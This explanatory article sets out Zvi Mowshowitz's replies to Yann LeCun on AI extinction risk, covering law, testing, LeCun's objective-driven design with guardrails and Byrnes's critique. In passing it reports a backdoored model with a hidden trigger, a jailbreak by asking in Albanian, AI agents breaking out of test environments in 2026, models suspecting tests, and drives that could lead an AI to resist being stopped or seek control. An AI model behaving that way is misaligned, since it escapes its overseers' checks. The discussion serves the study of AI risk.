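# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Yann LeCun on whether advanced AI could end humanity

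## Who are Mowshowitz and LeCun, and where do they disagree?

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped create deep learning, the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers AI weekly in his newsletter, "Don't Worry About the Vase". LeCun thinks that fears of human extinction from AI are unfounded and that engineers can make AI safe by designing it well. Mowshowitz thinks that AI more capable than people could kill everyone. Since 2023 he has replied to specific statements by LeCun, at length in one post and more briefly in his weekly issues.

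### Yann LeCun

Deep learning trains neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units, by adjusting the connections until the outputs are right. LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988. There he developed the convolutional neural network, a design suited to recognising images, and helped build a system for reading bank checks that the company NCR put into wide use. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The award citation credits the three with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). Journalists often call them the godfathers of AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about the technology, and LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

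LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. He was founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, for five years and chief AI scientist for seven, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. On 19 November 2025 he posted that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company to continue his research there, which he calls Advanced Machine Intelligence (quoted in Channels TV, 2025). The company, AMI Labs, was founded in December 2025 and is based in Paris. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive. LeCun is also still a professor at New York University.

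LeCun's change of job matters when reading him because it changed his commercial interests. Until the end of 2025, he spoke as a senior employee of a company that gave its language models away. He now speaks as chairman of AMI Labs, which has a rival technology to sell and presents safety as part of its appeal. *Official launch* (2026), which announced $1.03 billion from investors, promises systems that are "controllable and safe". Neither interest makes his arguments wrong, and he made the main ones well before he had a company of his own.

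### Zvi Mowshowitz

Before he wrote about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, designed games, set odds as a sports bookmaker and traded for firms including Jane Street, according to Think Like A Game Designer, a podcast whose host was once his teammate. He now writes about AI full-time, publishing five or more long posts a week. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the notes to a 2026 podcast interview, calls him the closest thing the field has to "a running chronicle".

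The core of the newsletter is a numbered weekly roundup. "AI #18" came out at the end of June 2023 and *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) on 3 December 2026, which works out at one a week without a gap. Each issue collects short items under standing headings such as new products, jobs, regulation and the week's podcasts. The contents list of *AI #27* has twenty-five entries, including a pair near the end titled "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone". A sceptic like LeCun would most naturally appear under the second, but he appears elsewhere too. "AI #18", for example, discusses one of his proposals under a heading about the difficulty of aligning a superintelligent AI.

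An item in one of Zvi Mowshowitz's roundups may be only a quotation and a few sentences of comment, written within days of the event, and he warns on his subscription page that corrections after posting are common. His short replies to LeCun often leave out premises he has argued for at length elsewhere, so a reader who sees one alone can easily take it for mere scorn. He is sometimes scornful, and after the dedicated post, which dealt with an exchange LeCun had on Twitter in April 2023, he even promised to stop covering LeCun unless circumstances changed substantially.

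### The basic terms

In this debate, existential risk means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Permanent rule by machines would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, Mowshowitz complains of people who treat alignment as "some sort of weird Boolean", a property that a system either has or lacks.

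Current chatbots rest on large language models, AI systems trained mainly to predict text. LeCun thinks these models lack a proper world model. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, he defines a world model as the part of a system that predicts the state of the world at time *t* + 1, given the state at time *t* and an action the system imagines taking. A system with a good world model can try out plans internally before it acts. LeCun wants to combine world models with guardrails, built-in costs or constraints meant to rule out harmful plans, in a design he calls objective-driven AI.

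Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and modify the model. LeCun usually calls this open source, and he has defended it as strongly as he has attacked talk of extinction.

### The two positions

LeCun accepts that machines will some day be as intelligent as people in every domain, including science, but he expects people to stay in charge. He told Manyika that "we will still be their boss". He thinks a system can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. Speaking to TIME in January 2024, he argued that humans evolved a drive for influence because they are a social species with hierarchies, and that an AI system would have no such drive unless someone built it in, which would be stupid and would find no buyers. In his view, makers set a system's goals, and safety is ordinary engineering, a long and arduous process of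 building stronger systems with guardrails and making them reliable as they improve. He doesn't expect a single day when someone switches on a giant computer and loses control of the world. If a bad system does appear, by accident or malice, he expects smarter good systems to take it down, much as police and armies deal with violent people. He also thinks human-level AI is some way off, because today's language models understand the physical world poorly, plan badly and need new ideas as well as more computing power. LeCun told Forlini that the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments were "totally preventable" and came from bad design and poor oversight.

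Mowshowitz starts with what happens if that engineering fails. He argues that people direct the future because nothing else on the planet can outthink them. If they build systems that can, and whose goals do not include human flourishing, control will pass to those systems and people will be unable to take it back. Since people could not try again after losing control, as an airline can after a crash, the problem has to be solved before such systems exist. His argument does not depend on a robot uprising or an overnight leap in ability. In *AI #18*, he allows that AI might overtake people gradually or abruptly, and thinks that, as things stood in 2023, either course would soon leave everyone "very, very dead". He also doesn't expect progress to pause at the human level, which he regards as a narrow band in the range of possible ability. But he does not think doom is inevitable, and in his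 Thanksgiving issue, *AI #196* (2026), he gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

Mowshowitz and LeCun agree on more than their tone suggests. Both expect machines to surpass people, and both think a good outcome is possible. They disagree about how soon machines will do so. LeCun thinks it will take several conceptual breakthroughs, whereas Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, adding "We also might not." They also disagree about what would be reassuring. LeCun conceded to TIME that there are millions of ways to build AI that would be bad or dangerous, but said "The question is whether there is a way that it will go right." One good way is enough to answer yes to that question, but Mowshowitz can grant that it exists and still worry about whether people who are racing one another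 will find it and stick to it.

### Four kinds of argument against extinction risk

"AI #18" contains a scheme that helps to place LeCun's arguments. The economist Tyler Cowen had questioned Geoffrey Hinton's reasons for alarm, and Mowshowitz, in defending Hinton, sorted the possible grounds for thinking that there is no meaningful risk of extinction into four:

1. People will not build AI systems more capable than themselves.
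2. People will build them, but can align them well enough that they are not dangerous.
3. Some of them will be unaligned, but unaligned systems would not be dangerous.
4. They might end humanity, and that would be acceptable or even good.

Mowshowitz introduces the list as "clown makeup style", after an internet joke in which a person puts on more clown makeup with each worse excuse. The joke implies that sceptics retreat down the list as each position fails. But he insists that he invented none of the four positions and has seen serious people defend each one.

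He also admits that the list puts the heavier burden on his own side. Any one of the four, if true, would justify going ahead at full speed, so a worried person has to refute all four. Mowshowitz, the former bookmaker, calls this arguing for "the entire parlay", a combined bet that pays only if every part wins.

Some invented numbers illustrate the burden. Suppose a person gives a 90 per cent chance that people will build superintelligence, a 50 per cent chance that they then fail to align it, and a 50 per cent chance that an unaligned one proves fatal. The chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 22 per cent. (The fourth argument is a value judgment, so it is not part of the calculation.) A worried person must have an answer at each step but does not need to be certain of any of them. Even somebody with serious doubts about two of the three steps ends up with a risk that few people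 would accept for an aircraft. To make the risk negligible, a sceptic needs great confidence in at least one of the arguments, or considerable confidence in several.

There are many ways AI could cause disaster, and Mowshowitz notes that ruling out one gives little comfort about the rest. LeCun's objection in the TIME interview rules out at most one of them. He called it preposterous that a giant computer would take over the world minutes after someone turned it on.

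In "AI #18" Mowshowitz applies the scheme to Hinton, who had always rejected the second, third and fourth arguments and relied only on the first. Hinton used to think that human brains learned in a way that artificial networks could not match. When he gave up that belief and came to expect AI more capable than people in five to twenty years, he had nothing left to reassure him and began to warn the public.

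LeCun relies on more arguments than Hinton did, mainly the second and third. He cannot use the first for the long run, since he expects machines to equal people in everything, and nothing he says suggests sympathy with the fourth, since he describes AI as a set of tools humans use to help themselves as a species. Guardrails, goals that makers choose and gradual improvement all belong to the second argument. Mowshowitz found the same argument in LeCun's part of a public debate in June 2023, in which LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. He summed it up as a promise that people would doubtless act responsibly. His summary is second-hand, because he declined to watch the debate after seeing a poll in which most of the audience found it not worth their time, and he worked from another writer's analysis. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate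 about AI x-risk*, a different and equally hostile account, also reports LeCun arguing that people will not be stupid enough to build dangerous AI and will reach a benevolent superintelligence by improving AI step by step.

Two of LeCun's claims fall under the third argument. The first is that intelligence alone does not make a system want control, so even a badly made one would have no reason to seize it. The second is that good systems would defeat a bad one that tried. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a later list that draws partly on a longer catalogue of disagreements by Mowshowitz, separates such claims under the labels "Why-skeptics" and "How-skeptics". The distinction is useful here because evidence that capable systems do seek control would weaken the first claim but not the second.

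LeCun does use a version of the first argument for the near term. He says that large language models will not lead to human-level AI, however large they grow, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he still considers them a dead end. Hinton believed something similar before he changed his mind, but LeCun thinks he knows what is missing and has raised a billion dollars to build it at AMI Labs. If AMI Labs succeeds, or if he is wrong about language models, this argument will no longer hold and he will have only the second and third to rely on.

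## Can law, testing and gradual engineering keep advanced AI safe?

LeCun expects people to stay in charge of advanced AI largely because they already pass laws on other powerful inventions, improve them by trial and error, and hold back those they know to be dangerous. He argued this in April 2023 in a quarrel on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz copied the exchange into a post with a short, angry commentary. Over the next few days he added LeCun's replies to Elon Musk and Max Tegmark.

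They also argued about whether people should talk about extinction. LeCun complained that such talk was depressing teenagers. Yudkowsky retorted that LeCun, as a lead employee at Facebook, had contributed to plenty of teenage depression himself, but added that this settled nothing. He said that news of a falling asteroid would depress teenagers too. LeCun replied that Yudkowsky was scaremongering about an asteroid that did not exist. LeCun's complaint therefore depends on the point in dispute, since the distress is needless only if the danger is unreal. He still makes the complaint, and Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him calling extinction fears "extremely destructive" and describing high-school students who had become depressed.

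### Companies and corporate law

LeCun argues that people have already used law to manage superhuman entities, such as large companies, which can do things no individual can. Legislators change a company's incentives rather than relying on its goodwill, and LeCun expects people to shape the objectives of AI systems in the same way.

LeCun had held this view for years. As Facebook's head of AI, he said in an interview quoted by the pop-culture site The Mary Sue that most companies were "just maximizing profits" and that rules and laws stopped the economy from going haywire. "It will be the same thing for AI," he said. In another early discussion, which the French site Parlons Futur reproduces, he compared the education and laws that shape human aims to a mechanism for adding new terms to a machine's objective. The machine's makers could use this mechanism to correct bad behaviour they had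 not foreseen.

Mowshowitz called the law argument "Obvious Nonsense". He found it absurd to think that creating entities more capable than people, and of unknown composition, was nothing to worry about, let alone that corporate law was the reason not to worry. He allowed that some form of rule of law might prove stable among AIs and that one could put some hope in it, but he objected to treating that hope as a solution so strong that no worry remained.

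Mowshowitz also borrowed a historical example from Daniel Eth, another participant in the discussion. The East India Company, one of the first great corporations, acquired armies and came to rule a large share of the world's population. The example is a good answer to the view that law controls powerful companies from the start. But the British Parliament brought the company under control in stages from 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. LeCun could cite the same history as proof that law catches up, though it doesn't show that law would catch up with something cleverer than the lawmakers, because the company's directors were no cleverer than Parliament.

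In the exchange, Yudkowsky doubted that a company is superhuman in the sense that matters. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat a large crowd of players who chose their moves together over the internet, despite their numbers and their expert advisers. Yudkowsky was not even sure that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension".

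A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that most economic work is more like an army than like chess, because adding people gets more done. Another reader answered that this is true of some tasks but not of finding loopholes in corporate law, where a company can do little better than its best human effort. That answer seems right, and it is a stronger objection to LeCun's comparison than the East India Company is. Courts and legislators can regulate companies because they can eventually understand what the companies' lawyers have thought of, but they might not be able to understand what a system much better at law than any lawyer came up with.

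A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about LeCun's proposals, made the cruder objection that people hurt one another despite their laws and that many governments make awful ones. LeCun can accept this, since he never claimed that laws work perfectly, only that people can live with the failures and correct them.

### Turbojets and second chances

In his reply to Tegmark, LeCun wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. In the longer passage that *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* preserves, he granted that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes have, but said that it "will not wipe out humanity". Elsewhere on Twitter he wrote that engineers usually build a prototype of a new technology, try it on a small scale, deploy it to a limited extent, fix the problems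 and then deploy it more widely, at which point governments set safety standards. When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, he objected to the word "solve". He wrote that nobody solves the safety of turbojets or of human societies either, because reliability comes from "continuous & iterative refinement".

The comparison contains two claims. The first is that it is too early to discuss the safety of superhuman AI. LeCun wrote that until somebody has a half-credible design for a superhuman system, people are "discussing the sex of angels", a proverbial pointless scholarly dispute. This is fair for detailed safety mechanisms, since an engineer in 1920 could not have specified a safety valve for an engine that nobody had invented. But people can often see what is at stake in a technology before they know how to build it. The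 same engineer could have said that an aircraft whose engines fail will come down.

The other claim is that mistakes will be small enough to learn from. When LeCun repeated the turbojet argument in his interview with TIME, the magazine added an editor's note saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety. People could learn from those crashes because each one killed only people in or near the aircraft and left everyone else free to investigate. LeCun thinks people will be able to learn from AI's mistakes in the same way because he expects AI to improve gradually. He called a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, "utterly impossible". One reader of Mowshowitz's post sympathised but found the phrase too strong. That reader put the probability of a takeoff lasting months at more than 10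 per cent and thought LeCun was implicitly ruling that out as well.

Mowshowitz's commentary does not reply separately to the turbojet comparison. The closest it comes is his response to the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who is on his own side but had suggested that people can eventually escape from any disaster short of extinction. Mowshowitz called this Obvious Nonsense too. Once people lose control of the future to smarter things that do not want them to flourish, he wrote, "you do not get that control back". A reader found hope in the rhesus macaque, which thrives in a world that humans run, but macaques do not decide what happens to that world. If Mowshowitz is right, engineers cannot fix a loss of control through gradual refinement. His claim is most convincing for a true superintelligence. He gives no argument in the post for systems only slightly more capable than people, and LeCun's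 confidence in correction is easier to share for those systems.

One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the others were being uncharitable to LeCun, who co-invented deep learning and had at least a rough plan for building human-level AI and making it safe. If LeCun's design became the dominant one, this reader argued, safety work would look much like the work on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each part of a self-driving car separately, but the parts interact with one another and with widely varying roads, so the whole car needs heavy, continuing investment in testing and backup systems. On this view, people who disagree with LeCun about safety probably disagree with him about how advanced AI will be built. This is a good defence, but LeCun's optimism then depends on developers adopting a design like his.

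### "The worst that can happen"

In the same reply to Tegmark, LeCun wrote that, at worst, people would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". Mowshowitz asked whether this wasn't logically a claim of zero risk.

He asked because a reader had disputed his description of LeCun's view. His post had originally said LeCun thought AI smarter than people posed zero threat, and the reader replied that LeCun had neither said nor implied this in the linked tweet. The reader took LeCun to mean that the problem looked manageable in various ways and the probability of doom was very low at present, so people could proceed, and reconsider if things began to look bleak. Mowshowitz edited the line to avoid a distraction but maintained that LeCun had expressed such a view many times. He left in a similar claim further down the post, where he writes that LeCun is "literally"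 saying superintelligent beings would pose "zero risk" because of corporate law.

The reader conceded that the remark about deployment implied either no threat or no chance of human error, but thought it important to distinguish "there is no threat" from "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop". Someone who says the second has every reason to support measuring the danger and building institutions that can slow development. The dispute is then about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. The reader doubted that most people shared LeCun's confidence that such a company would stop.

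The reader is right about the wording, since LeCun expected some people to get hurt and so was not claiming zero risk of every kind. But he seems to have thought extinction very unlikely and believed that his peers agreed. In a Facebook discussion around the same time, he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Hinton nor Bengio gave extinction any significant probability. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

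Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. For the worst outcome to be that an unsafe system is never deployed, developers would have to discover that it was unsafe, and every one of them would have to hold such systems back. LeCun explained why he trusts them in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, where he argued that people clever enough to build superintelligence could also give it good objectives. This doesn't show that a company with that ability would use it when in a hurry.

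Testing a model before release is also enough only if nothing serious can go wrong before then. In his roundup at the end of June 2023, Mowshowitz recommended Beth Barnes's account of her work at the Alignment Research Center, where she led a team that developed tests of whether AI models could copy themselves or take over. He approved of her view that developers should have to pass such tests before training a new model, not just before releasing it, because training can itself be dangerous. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 did no lasting harm to humanity, but they showed that a system can cause trouble while its makers are still testing it.

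### The charge of bad faith

Mowshowitz wrote that readers could think Yudkowsky was overconfident, or even "an arrogant jerk", but must still recognise that LeCun "is acting in bad faith and failing to make valid arguments".

The second half of that sentence can be checked, and it is largely fair for the law and deployment arguments. The first half is about LeCun's state of mind, and Mowshowitz's only evidence for it is that the arguments are poor, but sincere people often make poor arguments too. Several of his readers supplied a motive by citing the novelist Upton Sinclair, who remarked that a man seldom understands a point when he is paid not to. But the man Sinclair describes really does not understand, so if the remark fits LeCun, he is deceiving himself rather than arguing in bad faith. One reader guessed that LeCun was writing with Meta's personnel department in mind, and another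 replied that he could then have just kept quiet.

LeCun's consistency also counts against the charge. He used the law argument years before the quarrel, and he kept complaining about frightened teenagers after he left Meta. This does not prove he is sincere, especially since he now has his own company to promote, but it makes it less likely that he was making up excuses for Meta.

Mowshowitz was careless with LeCun's words more than once. LeCun had written that scientists learn to avoid deluding themselves by doing a PhD and getting their work past an adviser and peer reviewers. Mowshowitz took him "literally" to claim that this was the way to avoid believing false things, but a reader suggested that LeCun might have meant only that it was one way.

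Mowshowitz ended the post by saying that he would not have written it if LeCun had not been Meta's chief AI scientist, and that the exchange now documented LeCun's views well enough. Unless those views changed substantially or LeCun's actions became far more important, he wrote, "I commit to not covering him further." When readers asked how this fitted with his offer to update the post if LeCun replied, he said he would add replies in the same thread for a few days and otherwise return to LeCun only for "actual things happening" or a change of view. He asked readers to call him out if he broke the commitment, which he said he might.

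These exceptions were broad. He later counted LeCun's statement to the US Senate as one of them because he thought it mattered more than another argument on Twitter. But he had started writing about LeCun again long before that, within about two months of the promise.

### The Munk Debate

The occasion was a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, part of Canada's Munk Debates series. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

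About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate. Support fell by a few points during the evening, and LeCun and Mitchell won because the series awards victory to the side that changes more minds. Most of the audience still disagreed with them at the end.

Mowshowitz chose not to watch the debate because of the poll. That was a sensible reason, but the poll doesn't show which side argued better. In his roundup, he reported that the debate "by all accounts didn't go great" and complained that debates are terrible at converging on the truth, though he could not name a better alternative.

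Mowshowitz's second-hand summary of LeCun's case was that people would doubtless act responsibly. This is probably a fair statement of LeCun's conclusion, because LeCun had written in April that unsafe systems would not be deployed. But it is a weak basis for judging the reasons LeCun gave that evening.

LeCun and Mitchell's side also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from other problems. A critic who put the chance of extinction within fifty years above 10 per cent replied that this argument assumes the motion is false. If the risk is that high, it deserves attention however serious the other problems are, and if it is vanishingly small, it can be dismissed without the point about distraction.

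### Testing for benevolence

People need a way to recognize a threat if they are to stop in response to it. LeCun proposed that developers test an AI system for "benevolence" before deploying it, and Mowshowitz discussed the idea in the same June roundup.

Mowshowitz did not oppose testing itself. In that issue he also endorsed the advice that a developer should build a system ten times the size of its predecessor, check it thoroughly and then proceed, rather than jump straight to one a hundred times the size. LeCun could hardly object to that, but the two differ over how much passing a test would prove.

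Mowshowitz complained that LeCun had not defined benevolence. Engineers can test a jet engine because they know what thrust it should produce and what temperatures it must withstand. A test of benevolence needs a similarly clear standard, which is hard to provide. Some people might consider a system benevolent if it always obeys its user, and others if it refuses harmful orders, but those two systems would respond in opposite ways to a harmful request. Testers could still measure narrower things, such as whether a system lies to them, but the results would support a narrower conclusion.

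He also doubted that good behaviour in a test would carry over to new conditions. The same roundup and its comments include two small examples of how easily this can fail. Researchers had built a language model whose responses changed when it was given a hidden trigger, the words "mango pudding", and a tester who never typed those words would have had no reason to suspect anything. A reader reported that an early version of ChatGPT was much more willing to explain how to hot-wire a car when asked in Albanian than in English, Greek or Chinese. Neither failure required the model to deceive its testers. ChatGPT had probably learned its good behaviour mostly in widely used languages, and a test in English would have missed the problem.

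His last objection is that a capable AI system may recognise that it is being tested, and one with bad aims would then have a reason to behave well until the test was over. Aviation has no parallel, because a turbojet cannot detect that it is on a test bench. In 2023 this was mostly a prediction. Since then, testers have seen models voice suspicion that they are being tested. This shows that capable systems can suspect a test, but not that they behave better because of it. A model that suspected a test everywhere, even during real work, might behave the same way throughout. To find out whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour, testers would have to compare how it behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it does not, which is hard if it nearly always suspects one.

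## Would AI built around fixed objectives be safe by design?

LeCun relies on design as well as testing. He expects objective-driven AI to be safe because a harmful plan would score badly against its objectives, so the system would not choose it. He described the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he presented as a position paper rather than a technical one.

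### How the system chooses an action

The design has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the predictions. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, each module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would alter its output. It can therefore improve a plan gradually instead of guessing new ones at random.

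To choose an action, the system works through these steps:

1. Perception turns sensor data into a representation of the current state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
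6. The system carries out the first action, or the first few, then looks at the world again and makes a new plan.

For a plan that looks T steps ahead, the total cost F is

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

where C(s) is the cost of being in state s. A robot carrying a cup across a room might give a high cost to any state in which the cup is on the floor, and so reject a route that it predicts will end with a spill.

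Engineers call this method model-predictive control, and predictive models of this kind have been standard in their field since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs because the system learns its world model, and part of its cost, from experience. The cost of a state is the sum of a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the makers hard-wire. LeCun compares it to pain and hunger, and says it must not change through learning or outside interference, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost. To train it, the system takes a past state from memory, compares the critic's estimate with the intrinsic cost that followed, and reduces the squared difference. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, uses changes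 in the critic to represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

The critic matters for safety because the sum stops at step T. A plan can have a low sum through step T and lead to disaster afterwards, and only the critic can predict that. Its prediction is a guess based on past experience, even if the intrinsic cost never changes.

### Where the guardrails enter

LeCun's slides for a July 2023 talk at MIT divide the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the system is from its goal, and a guardrail objective, made of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" (LeCun, 2023). In the 2022 formula, such terms belong in the intrinsic cost. His slides from April 2026 still present the same arrangement.

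A guardrail can be a cost or a constraint, and LeCun uses both words. A cost adds a penalty for predicted harm, which a large enough gain on the task can outweigh. A constraint rules out any plan whose predicted harm exceeds a limit, whatever the gain. Constraints are safer, but they can leave a system with nothing it is allowed to do, since almost every useful action carries some small risk.

To make a guardrail immutable, the makers would have to fix its weight in the intrinsic cost as well as hard-wire its terms. In the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, and the configurator sets the weights so that the system can concentrate on different subgoals. If the configurator could set a hard-wired guardrail's weight close to zero, the guardrail would have almost no effect.

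LeCun also includes a faster mode for familiar tasks, in which the system reacts directly to what it perceives without using the world model or the cost. It learns these reactions by copying plans it previously worked out slowly, much as a learner driver's deliberate movements become habits. In this mode, a guardrail affects the system's actions only through the plans it copied, and doesn't check an action before the system takes it.

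### From "specifically designed" to "safe by design"

A reader of Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* quoted LeCun as saying in 2023 that it was preposterous to think intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over. "They would have to be specifically designed to do so," LeCun wrote, and he added that people would obviously design them not to. The reader thought this dismissed the possibility of alignment failures, but guessed that LeCun would retreat from the claim if pressed.

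LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful (quoted by Belshaw in *AI, domination, and moral character*). The example is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence produces ambition by itself. But a machine might still seek control because control would help it do something else, just as a scientist with no interest in power still needs a laboratory and a budget.

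LeCun emphasized the design more in his later statements. In his March 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, he promised systems that could plan and have common sense "yet are steerable and safe". At the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session, he said that current AI was "not very controllable". In Paris in February 2025, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning (further training a finished model) (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

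In August 2025 LeCun named two guardrails that he wanted in every AI system. The Learning Curve's *Guardrails and Glitches* describes them as submission to human instruction and a kind of maternal instinct to protect weaker beings, with "Don't run people over" as a simple example. Hinton had just proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" because he expected AI systems to try to get more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. LeCun wanted a similar safeguard but did not share Hinton's fear.

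LeCun made his strongest claim in February 2026, after Bengio told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals. LeCun replied that a system without an objective can do nothing useful. He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but blamed this on their lack of objectives, saying they merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wrote that in his own design, "by construction, the system *must* fulfill the goal we give it", and must also obey its guardrails. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the reply.

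These statements are consistent, but the later ones imply a harder engineering task. Developers would have to build submission and empathy into AI correctly, whereas the earlier statements imply that AI is safe as long as no one designs it to dominate.

Mowshowitz is not known to have replied directly to any of these four statements, made in 2023, in Paris, in August 2025 and in February 2026, though he may have answered one in a weekly issue. His known replies concern law, deployment and testing. The closest is his complaint that LeCun proposed to test for benevolence without defining it. That complaint would apply equally to a benevolence guardrail.

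Mowshowitz discussed safety by construction in *AI #129*, in August 2025, though not in reply to LeCun. Connor Leahy, another writer worried about AI, had argued that people make a complex artifact secure by restricting how they build it, not by building it without such limits and securing it later. That is close to LeCun's case against fine-tuning. Mowshowitz thought proof of safety "highly desirable but not strictly required", and doubted that anyone could prove much about a model made of 175 billion numbers produced by a poorly understood training process. A large learned world model would raise the same difficulty, whatever guardrails engineers attached to it.

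### When the prediction is wrong

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why the world model matters so much. Suppose a system compares three plans using this rule:

total cost = task cost + 10 × predicted harm

| Plan | Task cost | Predicted harm | Total the system calculates | True harm | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
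| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |

The guardrail keeps the system from choosing plan A, which would beat plan B on task cost alone. But the system picks plan C, the worst of the three, because it wrongly predicts that C is harmless. A heavier penalty would not help. Even if the system multiplied predicted harm by 1,000 instead of 10, plan C would still score 1, because its predicted harm is zero. A strict ban on any plan with predicted harm would also allow plan C.

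Searching through more plans makes this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose each plan independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious harm that the world model overlooks. A system that considers 1,000 plans then has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such plan, and a system that considers 10,000 is almost certain to. It won't always choose one, but it is looking for plans that use few resources, and skipping a precaution often saves resources.

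LeCun gives part of an answer in his paper, where he says a world model must represent several possible futures because the world is not fully predictable. Suppose the model gives plan C three equally likely outcomes, with harms of 0, 0 and 0.9. The average harm is 0.3, which gives a total of 4, so the system still picks C. If it instead judges each plan by its worst predicted outcome, C's total is 10 and the system picks B. This works only when at least one prediction includes the harm, and a system that always assumed the worst might do very little.

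Replanning also helps, because the system looks at the world again after the first action or two and can abandon plan C if the harm builds up slowly enough for it to notice. Replanning doesn't help if the first action does irreversible damage.

### Byrnes on the intrinsic cost

Plan C fails because of a bad prediction, even though the cost function measures harm correctly. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, thinks that nobody knows how to write such a cost function. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he says that the design could lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem to which LeCun's paper devotes a few sentences.

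Byrnes begins with the drives LeCun suggests, which include hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot penalized for low battery charge has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. One penalized for pain has a reason to prevent people from hurting it, and a curious one has a reason to get at interesting things without asking permission. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same things useful, including resources, survival and freedom from interference. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the idea, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

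This directly answers LeCun's claim that a system would want control only if somebody designed it to. His own list of possible drives includes feeling good "when influencing the state of the world". He meant this drive to encourage a robot to act, but it shows how a designer could reward something close to domination without intending to.

Byrnes argues that removing the problematic drives would not be enough, because the system may need curiosity to learn at all, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives it a use for money and power. His argument is strongest for systems that plan far ahead. A machine that plans only ten seconds ahead gains little from acquiring resources, and a warehouse robot may never need to plan much further. But LeCun wants human-level AI, and a system that runs a research programme has to plan over months or years.

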